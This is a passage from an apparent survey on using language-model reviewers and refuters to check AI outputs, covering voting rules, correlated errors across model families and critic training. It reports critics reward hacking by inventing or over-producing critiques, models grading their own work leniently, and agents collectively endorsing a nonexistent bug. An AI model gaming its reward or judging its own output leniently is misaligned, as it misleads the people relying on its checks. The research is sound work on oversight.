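| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One review | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Simple, 12 reviews | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

Huang and colleagues say the progressive variant consistently performs best, but for GPT-5-mini, 12 full reviews scored slightly higher at five times the cost.

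Balanced F1 also doesn't account for how common flaws are. If only 10% of proofs were flawed, GPT-5-mini's rates would give a precision of 49% with one review and 40% with the progressive variant. The progressive variant would catch more flawed proofs, but a person reading every rejected proof would find that a larger share were sound.

### Who was right about the disputed proofs

These false-alarm rates depend on the human grades. Huang and colleagues therefore read some proofs that the graders had marked correct but the progressive variant had rejected. They sorted the objections into critical errors the graders had missed, minor errors, and nonsense.

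| Model | Rejections read | Critical error | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Eight of Gemini's ten apparent false alarms were real flaws, while 18 of the small Qwen model's 20 were nonsense. Under the any-objection rule, one unfounded objection is enough to cause a rejection, so bad objections do more harm than under a majority vote. A developer who switches to a cheaper model to afford more reviews could end up with many more unfounded rejections.

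The models also failed in a different way, by giving real but minor errors too much weight. The prompt told them to accept a proof whose only problems were small and easy to fix, but nearly half of GPT-5's disputed rejections were over such problems. Under a majority vote, the other reviews might have overruled these rejections.

If the 20 GPT-5-mini cases are typical, about half of the false alarms in its 14% rate were objections to proofs with critical errors that the graders missed. But this check could only improve the method's score, because Huang and colleagues did not look for errors in proofs that both the graders and the model had accepted. Any errors they found there would have lowered the detection rate. They also judged the objections themselves, and the samples are small. The check is good evidence that strong models' objections are worth reading, but it can't provide a corrected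 false-alarm rate.

### Requiring more than one objection

The any-objection rule works badly when each reviewer often objects to sound outputs. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show this with a test of programs that look for invented or altered references in scientific papers. They searched three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv) for each reference's title and treated a title missing from a database as an objection. They then applied three verdict rules to the same search results. The last column assumes that 2% of references are bad, a rate they consider realistic for a conference.

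| Flag a reference if | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
| At least two lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

Under the any-objection rule, a flagged reference is hardly more likely to be bad than one picked at random, because no database covers everything and a real paper is often missing from at least one. Requiring all three databases to lack the title removes most false alarms, but it misses references that give a real title with the wrong authors or venue.

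Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater, counts a missing record only if the databases agree that it is missing, but it counts a record that contradicts the reference even without such agreement. It detected 82.0% with a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. They developed the program alongside the test, so they regard its results as an upper bound.

Naik and colleagues had the same problem with their prompts for finding errors in proofs. With all 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 with the strictest prompt alone. The 137 is optimistic, because an automated search had refined the prompts on those same proofs until nearly every error was caught by at least one prompt. The any-objection rule would also have rejected too many correct proofs to be usable. Even if each prompt rejected only 10% of correct proofs, well below the worst prompt's 37.3%, 12 independent prompts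 would together reject 72%.

For the final system, Naik and colleagues therefore searched again for prompts and a voting threshold that would also accept correct proofs. The resulting system makes 12 calls, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with specialized ones. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve, so it takes five objections to reject one. With GPT-OSS-120B, it missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of sound ones on the same 1,000 graded proofs that Huang and colleagues used. Naik and colleagues had tuned the system on part of that set, so its error rates on new proofs may be slightly higher.

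Both the threshold and the variety of prompts mattered. Running the best single prompt twelve times did worse than using the mixture of prompts, even with the threshold chosen afterwards to suit the repeated prompt. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Separate calls with different instructions are less likely to make the same mistake, so five objections from them are stronger evidence than five from one repeated prompt.

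Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, which rejects feedback on a student's program if at least four of 14 judges call it invalid. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. Choosing the threshold of four required human labels, so a team with different judges or a different task would need to label some of its own outputs.

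The veto is better than a majority vote, but it doesn't make up for weak judges. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would catch 23 of the 75 and wrongly reject 42 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the strictest judge, would catch 40 but wrongly reject 150. Its balanced accuracy is 69%, compared with 63% for the veto. A team that wants few wrong rejections might still prefer the veto.

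Jain and colleagues also found that the rule has to allow for missing votes. About 10% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, mostly because the output did not match the required format. A missing vote has the same effect as an objection if the rule counts approvals, but the same effect as no objection if it counts objections. The majority rule counted approvals. When the researchers recovered most of the missing votes, its worst error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The results of the veto, which counted objections, hardly changed.

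Counting a missing vote as "no objection" can also be unsafe, because a reviewer that crashed has provided no evidence that the output is sound. Kim and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a program treats a failed database connection as "no record found" and flags a real paper. Where possible, a system should rerun the failed review before counting the votes.

### When one objection should block

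Rejecting an output over a single objection makes sense if the expected cost of letting a flaw through is greater than the expected cost of rejecting a sound output. If P is the probability that the output is flawed, this means

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false rejection

In the 1,000-output example, P is 16% after a lone objection, so blocking is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about five times as much harm as a false rejection. That may be true of a payment or a security-critical code change, but probably not of a chatbot's restaurant recommendation. With two objections, P is 62%, and blocking is worthwhile even if a miss does somewhat less harm than a false rejection.

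An objection's content can matter more than the number of reviewers who raise it. If one reviewer runs the file function on `/safedir_old/salaries.txt` and the file opens, the function is faulty, even if 13 other reviewers approved it. A vague complaint that the path handling "may be unsafe" should count for less.

Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, distinguishes valid objections from false alarms in economic theory. In one project, Claude proposed results about a mechanism for discouraging grade inflation and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. Koren treated every objection as "a lead, not a verdict" and checked the algebra by hand. Valid objections included a concrete counterexample or pointed to a step that did not follow. False alarms tended to mistake a standard convention for an error or demand unnecessary generality. Codex overturned three of the claims, one with an explicit counterexample.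 This is a single case, and Koren says that the paper's mathematics remains unverified, but the same test is easy to apply elsewhere.

A low threshold is also reasonable when the author can try again, as an agent with BlackSwan does. Huang and colleagues used their method in a similar loop, where Gemini 3 Pro kept revising its proofs until they passed. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, it scored 13 out of 42 without the loop, 17 with 12 simple reviews per round, and 22 with the progressive variant. With only six problems, the difference between 17 and 22 could be chance. The loop used about eight to ten times as many tokens. False rejections can still do harm in such a loop. On another set of hard problems, the model sometimes changed a correct solution into a wrong one, and on one IMO problem its score fell from 6 to 4 under both kinds of review.

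In other cases, one objection should only trigger a closer look. In the 1,000-output example, a team could block the 67 outputs with at least two objections and examine the 219 with exactly one. If that examination made no mistakes, the team would still catch 83 flawed outputs but reject 20 sound ones instead of 204.

Shao and colleagues use a rule like this to label proofs for training. The model analyzes each proof several times, and further calls check whether the reported problems are real. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses giving that score hold up. If no analysis finds a legitimate problem, the proof gets full marks. The system discards all other proofs or sends them to a human expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts. Uncertain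 cases are easy to discard when collecting training data, but a team deciding whether to release a particular output needs someone to settle such cases.

Kim and colleagues do something similar with references. Their program settled 882 of 1,119 references and passed the 237 uncertain ones to a language model. With GPT-5.1 as that model, the combination caught 97.4% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the good ones. When GPT-5.1 examined every reference, with the same program as a tool, it caught 98.0% of the bad ones but wrongly flagged 47.0% of the good ones. Even with the 3.9% rate, if 2% of references were bad, about two of every three flags would be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that a flag lead to human review and never count as proof of misconduct.

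A team that can run only a few checks might reserve them for close votes. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculate when this works. Their model has nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time and a second check that is wrong 2% of the time. If the voters' mistakes are independent, checking only the 5–4 votes, about 8% of cases, cuts wrong verdicts from 1.96% to 0.47%.

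The result changes if the voters sometimes rely on the same bad evidence. Suppose this happens in 10% of cases, and each voter is then wrong 90% of the time. Unanimous verdicts are wrong 24% of the time. Checking votes of 5–4 and 6–3 leaves 9.98% of verdicts wrong, while checking the same number of cases at random leaves 9.41%. Checking unanimous votes first is the best policy in the model and leaves 6.73%. A team that doesn't know how often its reviewers fail together should therefore also check a random sample of the outputs that every reviewer approved.

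## Whether the critic makes the same mistakes as the author

A second reading adds something only when it catches a flaw that the first reading missed. If the critic has the same blind spots as the author, it will approve the author's mistakes, and more reviews of the same kind will add little. A review in the session where the model wrote the output is the least independent. A fresh session of the same model, which doesn't contain the author's reasoning, is more independent, and a model from another family may be more independent still. (A family is a group of related models from one developer, such as Claude or Gemini.)

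### How shared misses reduce the gain

The 1,000-output example assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently. Two of its reviewers, who each catch 30% of flawed outputs, would together catch 51%, because the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for reviewers whose mistakes overlap. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

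m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

The correlation ρ between the two reviewers' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same flaws. If both have miss rate m, adding the second reviewer raises the detection rate by (1 − ρ)m(1 − m), so a correlation of 0.4 removes 40% of the gain that independent misses would give.

The table shows how many of 100 flawed outputs at least one reviewer catches when the first reviewer catches 30.

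| Second reviewer | Correlation | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 |
| Catches 30 | 0 | 51 |
| Catches 30 | 0.26 | 46 |
| Catches 30 | 0.36 | 43 |
| Catches 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Catches 50 | 0.36 | 57 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. By these figures, replacing the second reviewer with an equally good one from another family would catch about two more flawed outputs per hundred. Replacing it with a reviewer that catches 50 per hundred would catch 13 more, even if the correlation stayed the same. The measurements come from 15 open models judging whether claims were true, so the correlation between two code critics may differ.

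One small benefit of shared mistakes is that false alarms overlap too, so the pair rejects fewer sound outputs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound outputs, the pair wrongly rejects 9.8% when their false alarms are independent, but 8.0% when the correlation is 0.36.

Agreement between reviewers also becomes weaker evidence. In the 1,000-output example, an output that passed five independent reviews had a 2.4% chance of being flawed. If the five reviewers always gave the same verdict, the chance would be 7.6%, the same as after a single review.

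Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But the panel was worth only about 2.0 independent judges on a set of pairwise preferences too.

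### The same session

People often ask a model to check what it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 frontier models and found that they often rate the same code or action more favorably when the conversation presents it as their own. The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the output itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had written it. A developer who tests a reviewer on prewritten examples will therefore underestimate how lenient it is with its own work.

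### A fresh session

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether reviewing in a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were then inserted into each, 150 in all. One error made a program that counts business days treat Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

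| Review | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, output only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, output and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It was slightly better than a single review in the same session, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

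Song first reported that this lead was significant, but later excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. The fresh-session runs also varied a lot, with F1 scores of 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. The fresh reviews were in English and the same-session ones in Korean, which may have affected both the reviewing and the program that matched findings to errors.

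A fresh session is still a sensible default because it avoids the bias toward the model's own work and uses few tokens. Song estimates about 5,000 tokens for a review, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical writing session. The critic can still be given the user's request without the author's reasoning. Reviews that included the request scored lower here, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.057), and without the request a critic can't check whether the output fulfils it.

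Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second fresh review helps more than one, using the same 30 texts and the same model. In one version, the reviewer asked questions, a separate session answered them, and a new reviewer read the text along with the answers. In another, a second fresh session reviewed the text without seeing the first review, and Song combined the findings from both. The table gives averages per text. The F1 scores are higher than in the earlier experiment because Song had improved the matching program.

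| Review | Inserted errors found (of 5) | False findings | Duplicate findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 37.6% |
| Two rounds with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 30.3% |
| Two fresh reviews, pooled | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 26.3% |

In the second round, reviewers found less than half an additional error per text and added three to five false findings. Song suggests that a reviewer who must find something new starts inventing flaws once the easy errors are gone. Reviewers who saw the questions and answers also tended to criticize the answers instead of the text.

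Song concludes that one round is best, but this depends on the scoring. Duplicate findings count as mistakes, although a program could merge them. If duplicates are excluded, pooling two reviews lowers precision from about 34% to 24%, instead of from 30% to 17%. The scoring also counts a real flaw as a false finding if Claude introduced it by accident. A team with a good validator might accept the extra false findings to catch 62% of the errors instead of 53%.

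For teams without a second model, Song recommends running three fresh reviews in parallel and keeping only the flaws that at least two of them report. This raised F1 to 39.3%, only slightly better than a single review.

### A different model family

Models from different companies are trained differently but still make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

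Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models will agree on the right answer when the key is wrong. Attractive wrong options probably explain more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Newer models show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of subjects, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. On harder questions, it was 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger pool of 67 models, there were 17 problems in a mathematics test (5.2%) that every model failed, about 2.5 times as many as the pairwise correlations would predict. The number of problems is small, but it suggests that some mistakes are common to every model, so adding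 a third or fourth family may help less than the pairwise correlations imply.

Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as two from the same family. They measured this with probes, small classifiers trained to read a verdict from each model's internal activity, rather than with the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it makes more sense to test a particular pair than to choose by family.

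Unclear instructions are another cause of shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which showed that programs written independently by people tend to fail on the same inputs. The new version used 48 programs written by coding agents. They failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, and many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification. A critic from a different model family may misunderstand an unclear specification in the same way as the author.

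Mixing models still helps somewhat. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), combining three or five programs from different models gave 43% to 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would allow. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for outside critics. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and calculated how much a model's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer. The gain was largest with a verifier from another model family, smaller with one from the same family, and smallest when the model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

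Some of this gain may not come from independence. A strong model's answers are more accurate to begin with, so checking its own answers leaves less room for improvement than checking a weaker model's. Many reasoning models also check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family, so the same model may find few further errors when it checks again.

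### A stronger critic or a different one

Developers often have to choose between a strong critic from the author's family and a weaker one from outside. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the 30 texts by Claude to three outside reviewers. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, scored between 24% and 27%, so coming from a different family did not make up for its lower ability.

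Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%). Of those 85, Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. By the earlier formula, the correlation between their misses was about 0.31. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors.

The mixture may have helped because GPT-5.4 was a stronger second reviewer, rather than because the models were different. The other two Claude runs found only 37 and 29 errors. On the texts for which all the reviews worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

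Which reviewer did better also depended on the type of text. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 42% and Claude 25%, but on code Claude was slightly ahead, at 41% to 37%. Outside reviewers also made mistakes that came from gaps in their knowledge, such as reporting that a real tool did not exist. By a rough keyword count, these mistakes accounted for 9% of their false findings.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's draft solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run the code, and had to return a final program. The table shows how many final programs passed the tests.

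| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude reviewed its own drafts better than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's failures but broke 13 working programs. Claude was also the best reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts. Because Claude was the stronger model on these problems, both results fit the rule of using the strongest available reviewer, whoever wrote the draft. GPT-5.5 also fixed many of its own mistakes, which a model with fixed blind spots could not have done.

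The set-up probably exaggerates the harm from a weak reviewer. A critic that only reports findings can't break a working program, although someone who acts on a false finding can. Some of the benefit was also superficial. In one case, Claude's fix was to remove formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading the program.

Giving the critic more thinking time is an alternative to using a different model. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review proposed changes to Django, a large web framework. All three accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort than at low effort. But at every setting, the wrong changes they accepted far outnumbered the correct ones they rejected, so extra effort doesn't remove the problem.

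### Outside critics in practice

In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used a critic from a second model family while searching for security flaws in widely used software. In one project, the critic found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that reviewers from the first family had approved. Reviewers can accept the same false findings as well as miss the same errors. In another project, more than 80 agents endorsed a flaw that did not exist.

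paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's response to the Claude Code team's account of its all-Claude review process, describes about five weeks of logs. In 51 cases, Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed and passed it. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another let a file path escape its folder, much like the flaw in the file function, so that one user could read another's files.

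This is one person's uncontrolled record. The serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. The Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been new. Claude also decided which findings were real, and it rejected about one in four. Most importantly, the log has no second Claude review of the same changes for comparison, so some of the 29 reviews may have succeeded because they were second attempts, not because they used a different model.

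LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 47% said that their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...*). CodeRabbit, which paid for the survey, sells AI code review and could profit from concern about this result. The agent's review is usually not the only check, since 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code.

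### Measuring the overlap

A team can measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap by inserting errors into some outputs and counting the errors that both reviewers miss. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require known errors. The team asks each reviewer about a claim and its opposite, such as "this function can open a file outside `/safedir`" and "this function cannot open a file outside `/safedir`". One of the claims must be false, so if both reviewers accept both claims, they share a mistake.

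The test can't detect a mistake when both reviewers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of those that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove this for only 2% to 11%. The other shared mistakes look the same as correct agreement, so a team still needs a validator or spot checks to find them.

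## Checking the critic's own findings

Someone has to check a critic's findings, whichever model family it comes from, because many of them are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over networks, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. According to Agarwal, they ended the scheme permanently after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as real flaws below 5%.

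### Why critics invent flaws

A critic told to find flaws in a sound output can return an empty list, but any flaws it reports will be false or trivial. In the 1,000-output example, where most outputs are sound, at least one of the five reviewers flags 287 outputs, and 204 of those are false alarms.

Training can make the problem worse. The model in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) earned a reward for covering the points in human critiques. It learned to write too many critiques, so its reward went up while its benchmark results got worse. When the researchers switched to a measure that also counts precision and trained for longer, the model began repeating identical critiques. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic rewarded for helping another model correct wrong answers became more aggressive, which raised the risk of turning right answers into wrong ones.

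A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts has no incentive to get its reasons right. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a critic that guesses whether an answer is right can be correct half the time. When it guesses correctly, its invented reasons earn the same reward as sound ones.

Even a neutral prompt can produce many false findings. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review circuit designs written in Verilog. The designs came in 114 pairs, one correct and one buggy, and each model saw one design at a time. The prompt asked for a verdict and a short reason, without telling the model to look for bugs. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed bugs 59 times.

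The false rejections often occurred because models misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that were not in the specification (about timing, for example), or objected to legal constructs from a newer version of the language. Repeating the review did not help. When Mahmud ran three models five times on each design, 93% to 94% of the designs got the same verdict every time.

In 15 cases, a model gave its verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average for three of the weaker reviewers. Telling these reviewers to trace the logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first, but making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points.

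Critics sometimes err by agreeing too readily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic was free to agree with the proposed answer, and for every pairing of models, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they fabricated objections to right ones. Both rates are shares of all debates, so they depend partly on how many of the proposed answers were wrong, but they suggest that a critic allowed to agree may become too lenient.

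### False, trivial and exaggerated findings

A finding can be bad without being false. The table gives three bad findings that a critic might report about the file function.

| Finding | Problem | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "The function opens `/etc/passwd`" | False | Run the function |
| "The name `full_path` is too long" | Trivial | Decide what the review is for |
| "Critical: anyone can read every file on the server" | Exaggerates a real flaw | Check which folder names begin with `/safedir` and who can call the function |

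Critics may now exaggerate faults more often than they invent them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines verifiers, the programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a benchmark task. In one part of the study, an AI agent called the auditor read the verifiers for 82 tasks, about 43,000 lines of code, and reported 723 suspected faults. A refuter then checked these reports and rejected 565 of them. In 83% of the rejections, the refuter said that the verifier was meant to behave that way or that the auditor had overstated the severity. In only 4% did it say that the auditor had invented numbers or misread code. The refuter was also a language model, so it may have excused some real faults as intended behavior.

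Agarwal saw the same tendency in a search for security flaws. Reviewers told to challenge the severity scores lowered them in 8 of 9 cases.

The false-alarm rate researchers report depends on which defects they dismiss as trivial. In Farrag's code-review experiment, 29 of the supposedly correct programs failed only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the program to handle. When models had to explain their verdicts and propose a fix, the false-alarm rate was 5.9% if these programs count as defective and 8.7% if they count as correct.

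A correct verdict can also rest on a false finding. In Mahmud's study, two models graded the explanations for all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled false. About 94% of the explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%. An evaluation that counts only verdicts would also give it credit for the flagged designs it explained wrongly, even though an engineer who followed those explanations would look for the bug in the wrong place.

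### Asking for a location and a failing case

The easiest filter to run is to require each finding to quote the place where the problem occurs. A simple program can then discard any finding whose quotation does not appear in the output. This removes few findings when the critic quotes accurately. Of the 723 findings in the audit by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 715 cited code that exists, so the check caught only eight.

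Requiring the critic to give a concrete case in which the output fails is more useful. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that calling the function with 35 and 21 leads to a call with 14 and 21, which repeats forever. A programmer can confirm this by hand in a minute. By contrast, a reviewer that objects to a circuit over an invented rule about reset style would struggle to name an input that produces the wrong output.

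A specific finding can still be false, as most findings from RLAC's biography critic were. Requiring a failing case can also suppress true findings, because some valid complaints have no failing input, such as a complaint that a manual is incomplete.

### A refuter that sees only the claim

Suppose a refuter checks every output flagged by the five reviewers in the 1,000-output example and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones.

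| Rule | Flawed outputs flagged (of 100) | Sound outputs flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of five objects | 83 | 204 | 29% |
| Any of five objects, then one refuter | 75 | 41 | 65% |
| Any of five objects, then two independent refuters | 67 | 8 | 89% |
| At least two of five object, no refuter | 47 | 20 | 70% |

The refuter raises precision from 29% to 65% and loses eight flawed outputs. Requiring two objections gives slightly higher precision but loses 36 of them. The refuter also adds little work here, since it reads only the 287 flagged outputs, whereas the original reviewers performed 5,000 reviews.

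If a refuter keeps a fraction *a* of true alarms and a fraction *b* of false ones, it multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by *a/b*, which is 4.5 in this example. A harsher refuter that keeps 45% of true alarms and 10% of false ones has the same ratio, so its precision is also 65%, but only 37 flawed outputs stay flagged. Precision alone therefore can't show whether a refuter is good. The gain from the second refuter assumes that the two refuters make mistakes independently.

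A good reason to withhold the critic's argument from the refuter is that models tend to follow reasoning they are shown. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges assessed proposed solutions to puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge accepted a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule and rerun the proposer's own examples without testing the rule on the question itself.

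Agarwal built a review method called Refute-or-Promote around this idea and used it to search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. In its final form, each suspected defect goes through four stages:

1. One agent argues that the defect is real while two try to disprove it. The two refuters see the claim but not the first agent's reasoning.
2. Two agents argue for the defect and three against it. Some of them get a full summary of the case, and others get only the claim.
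3. The defect has to show up in an actual test.
4. A critic from another model family reviews what is left.

Over 31 days, the method discarded about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. The first stage removed about 63% of them, and the second about 42% of the rest. By these figures, the refuters did nearly all of the filtering. The final version of the method discarded 25 of 30 candidates on two later projects.

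These numbers don't show how well the method works. Agarwal ran the study alone, changed the procedure along the way, assigned many of the discarded candidates to the stages that rejected them only afterwards, and did not test the method with a stage removed. Outsiders accepted many of the surviving findings, for example by fixing the software, which is good evidence that those findings were real, but nobody knows how many of the discarded candidates were also real.

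The refuters unanimously rejected at least one real defect because they thought nobody could trigger it in practice. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent tasked with finding a way for the defect to matter then found a realistic case. Agarwal suggests automating this by having a fresh agent argue for any finding that every refuter rejects, but has not tested the idea.

The opposite mistake happened in an earlier project, when more than 80 agents, including all ten dedicated reviewers, accepted a nonexistent defect as real. The agents shared one wrong assumption about how the software would respond, and none of them questioned it even when told to attack the finding. A fresh session then disproved the finding by compiling the software and running a test. Agarwal made testing compulsory after this.

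The refuter in the audit by Zhang, Bai and colleagues also saw only the finding and the source code. It could reject a finding on any of six grounds:

- The auditor misread the code.
- The faulty code can never run.
- Another check would catch the problem first.
- The behavior is intended.
- The finding contains invented numbers.
- The finding overstates the severity.

Any doubt counted as a refutation. The table compares how many findings survived in this audit, in Agarwal's study and in the review of the coffee brand's ordering agent.

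| Review | Findings | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refute-or-Promote | about 171 | about 36 | 21% |
| Audit of benchmark verifiers | 723 | 158 | 22% |
| Ordering agent | 147 | 85 | 58% |

The last review's higher survival rate doesn't mean that its critics were better. The rate depends on the instructions to the refuter and on how unsettled findings are counted. In the ordering-agent review, Zhang and colleagues counted only confirmed issues. If they had kept everything that the refuter did not explicitly reject, 125 findings (85%) would have survived.

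Requiring the refuter to reject a finding on any doubt makes sense when each false finding wastes a volunteer maintainer's time, but less so for a payment system, where a defect that is hard to prove may still be expensive. A team can estimate how many real defects the rule rejects by having a person examine a random sample of the rejected findings.

### A model that grades the critique

A refuter checks one finding at a time. Another option is to train a model to grade the critic's whole analysis, and then use its grades to train the critic.

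Shao and colleagues did this for DeepSeekMath-V2, the system that requires a proof to pass 64 analyses. Its critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and then gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The initial training compared the critic's score s′ with an expert's score s:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here, format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof has a fatal error in its third step, so the expert gives it 0. A critic that overlooks this error but invents one in the fifth step can also give 0, and it earns the full reward of 1. The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, because an invented error that lowers the score of a sound proof also lowers the reward.

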